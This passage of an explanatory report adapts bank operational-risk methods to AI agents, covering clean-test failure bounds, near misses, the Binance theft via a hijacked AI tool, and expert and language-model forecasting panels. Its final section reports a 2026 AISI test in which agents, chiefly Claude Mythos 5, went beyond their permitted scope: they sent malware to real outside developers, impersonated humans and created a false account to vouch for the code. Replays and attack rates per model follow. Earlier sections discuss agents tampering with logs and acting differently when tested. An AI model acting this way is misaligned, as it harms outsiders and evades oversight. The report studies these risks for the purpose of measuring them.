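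Curti and Migueis found that a bank's losses from up to three years earlier helped to predict its future losses, and that losses at similar banks added information. The number of past losses was generally a better predictor than their average size. They think past losses reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls and its attitude to risk. Their findings partly contradict the Prudential Regulation Authority's view that one rare loss is a poor guide to the next, although they studied each bank's total quarterly losses and the Authority was discussing individual events.

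The date of a loss can mislead too. *Op risk past is prologue for UK banks* points out that a fine stays in a bank's loss history for years after the bank has fixed the failures that led to it. Under the new Basel rules, the ten-year window depends on when the bank incurred the fine, not on when the misconduct occurred. An incident log for AI agents should record when each failure occurred, which model version was in use at the time, and when the failure was discovered.

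### Challenge, records and triggers

Before a bank uses an estimate, someone needs to question it. The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS required banks to have the system validated by people who had not built or run it, or to have the validation independently reviewed. They also expected banks to compare scenario results with actual losses and to learn from past workshops.

*Operational Risk Working Party* (Kelliher, Acharyya and colleagues, 2024), a guide for actuaries, lists mistakes that a reviewer can look for. One is confusion about conditional losses. If an event happens once in five years, the worst one in 20 such events is a 1-in-100-year loss, but experts often give a 1-in-20-year loss instead. Another is trusting the controls too much, so the record should list which controls fail in the scenario. Experts also often settle on a loss figure in the workshop, and nobody checks it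 afterwards.

The same guide recommends that senior managers sign off the scenarios for their own areas, because otherwise they may leave the work to junior staff. But a manager may lower an embarrassing estimate. The bank can keep the sign-off and limit this risk by recording the estimate before and after the manager's review, with a reason for any change.

The record should let a knowledgeable outsider understand the model without having to ask its developers. Kelliher and colleagues also want it to include disagreements between experts and the scenarios the workshop discarded. For an AI agent, the record should also state the agent's model version, its permissions and the test results the panel saw.

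Somebody also has to watch for the triggers that call for a review. At banks that ORX rates as advanced, named people monitor agreed measures and act when one crosses its limit. A limited change may need only a desk review instead of a new workshop. If the bank decides to leave an estimate unchanged, it has to document the evidence for that too. For the log-tampering scenario, a company might use these triggers:

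| Trigger | Who watches for it | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| A new underlying model | The team that releases the agent | The rate per task and the relevance of old data |
| Twice as many customers let the agent write to its logs | The product team | The exposure, usually without a workshop |
| A safeguard blocks a new kind of tampering | Incident responders | The possible routes and the safeguard's reliability |
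| A similar incident at another company | The security team | Whether the same route exists here |

The number of incidents can also be a trigger. If the panel expects three a year and is right, eight or more will occur in only about 1% of years. The company can agree in advance to reconvene the panel as soon as it counts eight in a year, which makes them harder to explain away.

### What a clean test can rule out

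Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the usual 95% upper limit on p is 3 failures per 10,000 tasks. An agent with a failure rate at that limit would have about 300 serious failures in a million tasks.

Generally, dividing three by the number of clean tests gives the upper limit on the failure rate. To show with the same confidence that an agent fails less than once in ten million tasks, a company would need about 30 million clean tests. For a rate of once in 500 million, it would need 1.5 billion.

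Such a test can still rule out high estimates. If the agent failed once in 1,000 tasks, as one expert might estimate, the chance of it completing 10,000 tasks without a failure would be about 1 in 22,000, so that expert is almost certainly wrong about the tasks tested. But the result gives the company almost no reason to prefer an estimate of once in 500 million to one of once in a million, because a clean test is very likely under both.

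A gamma prior with a mean of one failure in 500 million tasks and a shape of 0.5 has a rate parameter of 250 million tasks. Another 10,000 tests without a failure lower its mean by 0.004%. A developer who says these tests confirm the panel's estimate is therefore overstating the evidence.

Even the upper limit depends on the quality of the test. If the graders notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000. If the 10,000 tasks consist of 100 close variants of each of 100 originals, and the agent treats all variants of a task alike, the company effectively has 100 tests and a limit of 3%. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the agent behaves the same way in testing as in real use.

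### Near misses and incident reports

Near misses are more common than serious failures, so they provide data sooner. Kelliher and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a bank's loss data include them, along with mistakes that happened to make money. For example, if a trader buys the wrong shares just before their price rises, the controls have still failed.

An agent has a near miss if, for example, it tries to alter a log and a permission check blocks it. Suppose a company records 40 such attempts in 100 million tasks, and experts think the check fails once in 1,000 attempts. The expected rate of successful tampering is then one in 2.5 billion tasks. The company measured the number of attempts, but the experts estimated the check's failure rate, and their estimate may be too optimistic. An agent that finds a way past the check may also avoid the system that counts attempts. The company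 should therefore keep a second log that the agent cannot write to.

A rise in recorded near misses can also mean that people have become better at reporting them. Kelliher and colleagues warn that fear can stop staff from reporting losses and weak controls, which makes a bank look safer than it is. Similarly, a company that punishes engineers for incidents may record very few because engineers don't report them. It can check for this by comparing voluntary reports with automatic alerts and random audits.

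Comparing two independent sources can help roughly estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose customers report 30 incidents, an audit of the logs finds 20, and six appear in both. Customers reported six of the audit's 20 incidents, or 30%. If they reported 30% of all incidents, the total is about 100, of which the company knows about 44. The true total is probably higher, because obvious incidents tend to appear in both sources and subtle ones in neither.

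Public incident databases are less suitable for estimating frequency. They rely heavily on news reports, which tend to cover large and unusual failures, and they seldom record how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Shevchenko and Wüthrich note that industry loss data typically leave out some firms that collapsed, which may have had the worst losses. Incident databases have a similar gap, because a start-up that closed after its agent destroyed customers' data might never file a report. A panel can still use a public database to find routes to failure that its own members have missed.

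### Data from superseded models

When a developer replaces a model, the old model's record is still somewhat informative. One way to use it is to count each old task as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old model caused three serious incidents in 600 million tasks, and the experts give its record a weight of 20%. The record then counts as 0.6 incidents in 120 million tasks. If the new model completes 200 million tasks without an incident, the combined estimate is 0.6 incidents in 320 million tasks, or about one in 530 million. If the old record had full weight, the estimate would be about one in 270 million.

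The experts have to judge how much weight to give data from the earlier agent, based on what has changed. If the new agent uses the same tools, permissions and monitoring, data on failures that depend mostly on those should get a high weight, and data on failures that come from the model itself should get a lower one. The analyst should show the result with several weights, since no calculation can identify the right one.

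A company that deletes every old incident once the developer has fixed its cause will always have a clean record, however often its agents fail. The fix is a good reason to expect fewer repetitions of that incident, but each new version may bring its own flaws. How often new versions have produced unexpected failures in the past is therefore useful evidence about the next version.

### The Binance theft

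In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026) that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of a Binance AI tool, according to a Futurism report that month. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that hijacking the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

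Suppose a payments company has a scenario in which criminals take over one of its internal AI agents and steal money. The theft shows that attackers can use this route, so the company should add it to its fault tree if it isn't already there. It should also find out which of its tools can approve payments or reach passwords, and whether a fake job interview could give an attacker access to an employee's computer.

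The company may believe that its own controls would have stopped an attack that caused a loss at another firm. Kelliher and colleagues accept that such a loss may be irrelevant if it depended on a weakness the company lacks, such as outdated software. But before the company excludes the loss, they advise considering whether its own controls could fail. A red team could test those controls by trying the same route.

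The estimated frequency should rise, but probably not by much. As an invented example, suppose that before the Binance theft the panel expected one such attack per 1,000 firm-years and gave that prior the same weight as 500 firm-years of data. It then finds one attack among 250 comparable firms over two years, which adds another 500 firm-years. The new estimate is 1.5 per 1,000 firm-years. Without the theft, it would have been 0.5. An expert who thinks only about Binance will forget the 499 firm-years without such an attack. The theft also counts as only one event, even if hundreds of news articles describe it.

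The panel also has to choose the period and the comparable firms for reasons unrelated to the Binance theft. If it counts only large cryptocurrency exchanges in October 2026, the frequency will look very high. If the experts gave their first estimates after reading about the theft, the analyst should not add it again as data.

The $6.3 billion Binance figure is a poor guide to severity at another company. A firm whose agent can reach only $50 million cannot lose billions in the same way, although it may also have to pay for repairs and compensation. The panel should estimate how much an attacker could move before someone stopped the transfers, and use the Binance figure only as evidence that a theft can reach that size when that much money is accessible.

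The panel also should not count the whole loss as uplift from AI. If Segal is right about the other steps, the attackers might have found another way to the money without the tool, and the public reports do not show how likely that was. The theft also provides almost no evidence about misalignment, because people planned it and hijacked the tool. The panel should therefore not change its estimate of how often an agent alters its logs on its own initiative.

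## Expert and language-model panels on AI misuse

Several research groups have asked experts to estimate in advance how much AI helps attackers, mainly with cyber attacks and biological weapons. Some have also asked language models the same questions.

### SaferAI's cyber panel

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's four-factor method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The paper bases its figures for risk without AI on past cases and data from police, governments and security companies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each set of figures.

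To estimate what AI adds, the researchers used two benchmarks as measures of a model's ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. They asked experts to estimate the factors, including the chance of success at each step, for attackers with an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

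Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached, nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals encrypt and steal its files and demand payment. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to make up to 50 estimates a round. Each estimate used the four-step interval question, so a round could require up to 200 numbers, plus written reasons. To reduce the load, the researchers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI.

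The panel followed the IDEA protocol. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, led the online discussion. Murray and colleagues write that the superforecasters also questioned the experts' reasoning, and that the experts received simple calibration exercises because specialists may have little practice with probabilities.

A computer then simulated the total damage. In each run, it picked one expert at random and drew a value for every factor from that expert's answers, so an expert who expected both many more attackers and much larger ransoms contributed both to the same run. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers used a curve with a mean of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the lowest, most likely and highest numbers of attacker groups are 5, 10 and 60, the mean is (5 + 4 × 10 + 60) ÷ 6 = 17.5.

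### Where the nine experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the ransom, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks became harder, disagreement about quantities grew, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step succeeds 60% of the time without AI, an expert can predict an increase of at most two-thirds, but can predict 100 times as many attackers. A hacking benchmark also gives little evidence about how many people will take up crime.

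The researchers tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if everyone had the same information. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it, because an expert who knows something the others have missed has good reason to be both far from the average and confident.

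Some answers look like mistakes. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its level without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every task from the easiest to the hardest. In a simulation that picks among nine experts with equal probability, each expert's answers determine about 11% of the runs, so a single misread question can noticeably change the total.

### Results for the nine scenarios

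The researchers could not repeat this process for the other eight scenarios, so they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to estimate the uplift in those. The comparisons between scenarios therefore rest mostly on the model's estimates. They cover two levels of AI ability, which are the best scores as of October 2025 (55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench) and a hypothetical AI that solves every task in both benchmarks.

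With the AI of October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing. It rose further with the hypothetical AI. No single factor was the main cause across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of them.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, access to AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. In its written reasons, the model mentioned that unreliable tools could mislead skilled attackers. The researchers also traced the reduction to the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those for attacks without AI. In the example above, the mean without AI was 17.5 groups. If the model raises the most likely number from 10 to 12 but gives limits of 8 and 16, the new mean is (8 + 48 + 16) ÷ 6 = 12. The mean falls by almost a third even though the best guess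 rises by 20%.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks deserve attention first. Such comparisons are reasonable when the differences are large, but the example shows that the width of a range can even reverse the direction of an effect. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage.

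### When a model solves the whole benchmark

AI models' scores on Cybench have risen very quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% later that year. The state of the art in the study is now more than a year old. A company assessing a model from late 2026 has to look up that model's scores and use the estimates for a harder task.

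The mapping gives the same estimate to every model that can solve the hardest task, whether the model only just solves it or is far more capable. If damage keeps rising with ability, that estimate is only a lower limit for the more capable models.

The estimates for the top of both benchmarks are the least certain. The experts had to imagine an AI that nobody had seen, and among their estimates of quantities, they disagreed most on these. Users of the mapping rely on these estimates more as models approach the top of both benchmarks. Now that models are closer to that level, the experts could observe what they do and estimate again.

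Replacing the benchmarks would require up to 50 new estimates from each expert. It would take less work to add two harder tasks to the existing scale and ask only about those, which comes to 20 estimates for ten factors. The panel could also re-estimate one old task to show whether its views have changed since 2025.

### A panel of 272 experts

SaferAI asked a few people detailed questions about one kind of attack. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 people in 37 countries about 24 broad risks, including cyber attacks, false information and unemployment. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

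Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions to qualify. The researchers recruited them through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people invited directly or through referrals, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

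The study used the Delphi method, with three online rounds in September, October and November 2025. The researchers passed on the experts' reasons as well as their ratings. In all, 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks the panel rated most severe.

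| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030 under business as usual, and all 24 at least a 5% chance even with pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates as if the risks were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance that one or more of the 18 becomes catastrophic. The risks overlap and probably tend to occur together, and nobody asked the experts for the combined probability.

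They also describe the figures as a summary of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The intervals in the table cover only the variation from sampling these experts, so they would not widen if the whole panel erred in the same direction.

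The threshold for catastrophe is also a problem because, taken literally, it treats a million deaths and $100 billion as equivalent, which values a life at $100,000. An expert who thought mainly about money could reach the top level much more easily than one who thought about deaths. The researchers had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks seemed to be causing more than that every year.

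### From 24 broad risks to one agent

Suppose the developer of a coding agent wants to know how likely criminals are to use the agent in a catastrophic cyber attack. The study's figure for weapons and cyber attacks is 21% over five years, or about 4.6% a year at a constant rate. But that figure covers every AI system in the world, and it includes bioweapons and autonomous weapons.

The developer would have to guess what share of such catastrophes would come from hacking with AI agents, say 10% to 50%, and what share of those would involve its own product, say 0.1% to 10%. The resulting estimate is between about 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 400 a year. The high end is 500 times the low end, entirely because of the developer's two guesses. The estimate also does not cover a $1 million incident, which is what most of the agent's customers are likely to face.

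The broad ratings are more useful for choosing scenarios. If the panel ranks a kind of harm near the top and the developer has no scenario for it, the developer should find out why. The experts' written reasons can also suggest missing branches for a fault tree. The global figure offers a rough check on estimates for a single agent. If a panel gives one agent a 10% yearly chance of contributing to a $100 billion attack, more than twice the figure for all AI systems together, someone should ask the panel what evidence supports its estimate.

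The drop from 21% to 12% can't show how well any particular safeguard works. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" efforts short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

### Biological risk and two checks against outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a narrower exercise, in which 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI.

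The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, but that fell to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. This kind of estimate is more useful to a developer than a single probability because it gives the expected effect of a stated set of measures.

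Most participants thought no AI would match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Anyone who took the 1.5% figure literally should then have raised their estimate for 2028 fivefold.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed a later panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after the o3 result. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The panel was made up of different people, and the definition was slightly wider because it also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that the forecast "if AI can do this, the risk is five times as high" predicts what experts will believe once AI can do it.

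The later panel also forecast the result of a randomised trial, which gave a much clearer check on the panel's forecasts. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted three laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The table shows the median forecasts of how many would complete all three tasks.

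| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages amount to about five people in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, a modest benefit from language models is still possible, but the results contradict the typical forecast. If the true success rate had been 27%, about 20 people in the second group would have finished.

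Superforecasters did best and virologists worst, although the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites a survey with a similar result, in which superforecasters gave better ranges than academics for the effects of development programmes two to nine years later. It also mentions a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, for which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance of biological attacks from 2013 to 2022. That period is over, so someone could now score the estimates, although rare events make a weak test.

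In the two checks, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. SaferAI's experts had to make the same kind of inference, from benchmark tasks to real crimes. The gap between the two may be smaller for hacking, which happens on a computer, but nobody has run a comparable trial for their ransomware scenario.

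After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some of the narrowing may be herding.

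### Language models as panel members

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes human specialists as the most valid source of estimates. Because specialists are scarce, it lists forecasters and language models as possible substitutes or supplements. It adds that nobody yet knows whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much a model helps with a given step of a cyber attack.

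SaferAI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and the same ransomware questions it had asked the human panel. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%. The model also gave narrower ranges, especially for the most capable AI, where the humans had become less certain.

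These differences multiply, so if the model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 60% lower than the humans', its total would be about one-sixteenth of theirs. In some cases, the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the model's. SaferAI used the same model for the other eight scenarios, and acknowledges that it may have underestimated the risk in those too.

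Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested the idea more systematically. They created panels of five simulated experts, using either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1. Between rounds, another copy of the model summarised the experts' answers without attributing them. The process takes minutes, whereas a human Delphi study takes months.

To test the panels against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a security benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. The correlation between estimates and true values was 0.87 to 0.95 in the paper's first version and 0.91 to 0.98 in the current one. This shows that the panels can rank agents well, but part of the correlation is easy to achieve. On BountyBench, using the average score for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79. Correlation also doesn't detect consistent exaggeration,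 since estimates that are all twice the true value would correlate perfectly.

They then compared the language-model panels with two human panels from an earlier SaferAI study. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from human panel A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points, so the GPT-5.1 panel must have differed from panel B by at least 11.6 points on average. Its agreement with panel A is not strong support for the language model, because nobody knows which human panel was closer to the truth.

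When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware exercise, the simulated experts again stayed close to the humans on probabilities but differed from them on counts. Both panels also put the ransom lower with AI than without it, and the written reasons showed why. The briefing gave a 30% payment rate and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. SaferAI's own scenario for large companies also produced a lower ransom with AI, so that question is worth checking for the same ambiguity.

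Expert profiles simulated by the same language model give similar estimates. In the first round, two profiles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same profile on two models differed by 4.8. After the panels exchanged summaries, the gap between profiles fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five profiles on one model are therefore a poor substitute for five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging the uncertainty from the first round and from the disagreement between models.

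### Why close agreement says little about rare harms

The comparisons by SaferAI and by Lorenz and Fritz mostly involved large probabilities. In the comparison with the two human panels, for example, average estimates ran from about 27% to 82%. A gap of 5 percentage points is small on that scale but could be enormous for a rare harm. Estimates of 5% and 0.001% differ by less than 5 points, but the first is 5,000 times the second.

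The tests against known answers have the same limitation. A model's ability to tell whether an agent solves 20% or 60% of benchmark tasks does not show that it can distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million. Lorenz and Fritz had no true values for the real targets, such as the number of extra ransomware attacks. Agreement with human experts on these targets is weak evidence that a model is accurate, because the experts may be wrong and the model has learned from much of what they have written.

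Another study in Lorenz and Fritz's series of comparisons suggests that agreement is worse on less familiar questions. They gave their panels questions about melting ice sheets that climate scientists had already answered. Under strong warming, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 were about 65 mm, roughly half the scientists' 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

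### Bots and professional forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide a much larger test against real outcomes. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best of 173 AI bots on 99 questions in spring 2026. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −1.25, up from −20.03 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer. Neither the spring gap nor the summer gap was statistically significant.

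On another benchmark, ForecastBench, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. This comparison is less direct because the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

These results are a good reason to include language models in a panel, particularly to find base rates and forecast ordinary quantities such as customer numbers. Typical questions were about Tesla's deliveries in the next quarter or whether OpenAI would file for a share listing by a given date. As with seed questions, 99 such forecasts can't show whether a system's estimates of 1 in 1,000 are accurate.

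The software can even prevent a low answer. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from several models and raised any result below 5% to 5%, because its scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for an event that happens. This does little harm on ordinary questions, but for an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would give an answer 500 times too high. A company should check for such limits before using an existing forecasting system for rare failures.

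### Shared errors

Adding more bots to a team does not necessarily improve its forecasts. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten. This was partly because some bots were weak, but even good models tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) put 568 yes-or-no questions to older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula for correlated experts, three models this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. All three also overestimated how often the answer would be yes by 7 to 14 percentage points, which would matter a great deal for events that almost never happen.

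The figure of 0.77 probably overstates the problem. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Two forecasters who always say 50% would have identical errors on every question because the outcomes are the same. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figure was calculated the same way.

Evidence from numerical estimates avoids this difficulty. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that estimated quantities of very different sizes. Their errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of outliers. Averaging all 15 models did not reduce their common bias, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four. Asking one model repeatedly reduces random variation but not that model's bias.

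Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Aitchison and colleagues therefore suggest choosing models partly for their differences. In their best combination of five forecasts, removing Grok 4 did the most harm, although it ranked only third on its own. Its removal worsened the combined forecast by about 1.7 points, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1. They used only 113 questions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

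### Models judging their own kind

SaferAI's study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate every expert on its panel and treated the model's own Cybench score as the state of the art. The model was therefore estimating how much a model like itself would help criminals. Its estimates might have been inaccurate, because most of the text it learned from describes earlier, weaker models. Its training to refuse harmful requests might also lead it to understate how useful it would be.

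The low estimates fit this suspicion but don't confirm it. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave higher estimates of extra attackers and attacks than the humans did in Lorenz and Fritz's version of the exercise, at least for the more capable AI. The difference could come from the wording of the questions or from the models themselves.

An analyst could test for the bias by asking models from several companies to assess the same set of agents, including each company's own, with the names removed. If each model gives its own company's agent a lower risk than the others do, the analyst should leave out those self-assessments. The test would miss an error that all the models share, such as overlooking a new attack method that nobody has described in writing. To catch that, the panel still needs people who investigate real attacks.

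A developer that uses its own model as the panel also has the same conflict of interest as one that uses its own staff. Because another run costs almost nothing, it may be more tempted to try different profiles and wordings until it gets a reassuring number. Recording the model, the instructions and the planned number of runs before the first estimate would make this harder, and would let an outside reviewer repeat the exercise with a competitor's model.

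## Estimating misalignment in deployed agents

Experts who estimate misuse can start from what criminals already do. SaferAI's panel, for example, had figures for ransomware attacks without AI and only had to estimate what AI would change. Experts who estimate misalignment have no such starting point, because an agent can't have acted harmfully before it existed.

The closest case in banking to a misaligned agent is the rogue trader, who also has legitimate access to the firm's systems, pursues goals his employer did not intend and falsifies records. But if one trader goes rogue, most of the others probably won't, whereas copies of an AI agent run on the same model and share its flaws. Developers may also replace a model within months, which gives them less time to observe it than a bank has with its traders. An auditor can inspect a trader's past positions whether or not he expected the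 audit, but an agent may recognise a test and behave better than it does at work. Banks also know roughly why traders go rogue, often to earn a bonus or hide an earlier loss, while experts still disagree about why agents take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a serious case during its own testing. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a hacking exercise in which an agent had to find protected data inside a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

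On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A review found that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run, in which the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. After detecting a test machine contacting GitHub, a code-sharing site, it submitted malware to a project there, expecting the machine to download it. The project's developers had no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 also emailed the maintainers, posing as a human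 user, and when an outside developer warned them about the code, it created another account to vouch for it. The maintainers never accepted the code, and the run ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process.

UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented the agent from succeeding. It also concluded that the faulty instructions did not fully explain the behaviour. In some runs, the agent acted this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

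### What the replays showed

The institute and Anthropic each replayed the worst run many times without internet access, using an AI model to simulate the results of the agent's actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's October report, describes replays that started just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still did so in three of 25.

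Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day. Anthropic had also tried intervening earlier in the run, and Bot Mutiny reports the results. In replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic rewrote parts of the model's previous reasoning so that they mentioned possible harm to real people. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edits made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggested that a kind of momentum might explain this.

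The two sets of replays are consistent because a warning worked much better before the attack than during it. A panel that asks for "the probability that the agent stops itself" therefore needs to state at what point. The replays also show that an agent's answers to questions about harm are weak evidence of what it will do midway through a long task. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested this way often continued attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people.

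The same researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, two to five times each. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
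| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

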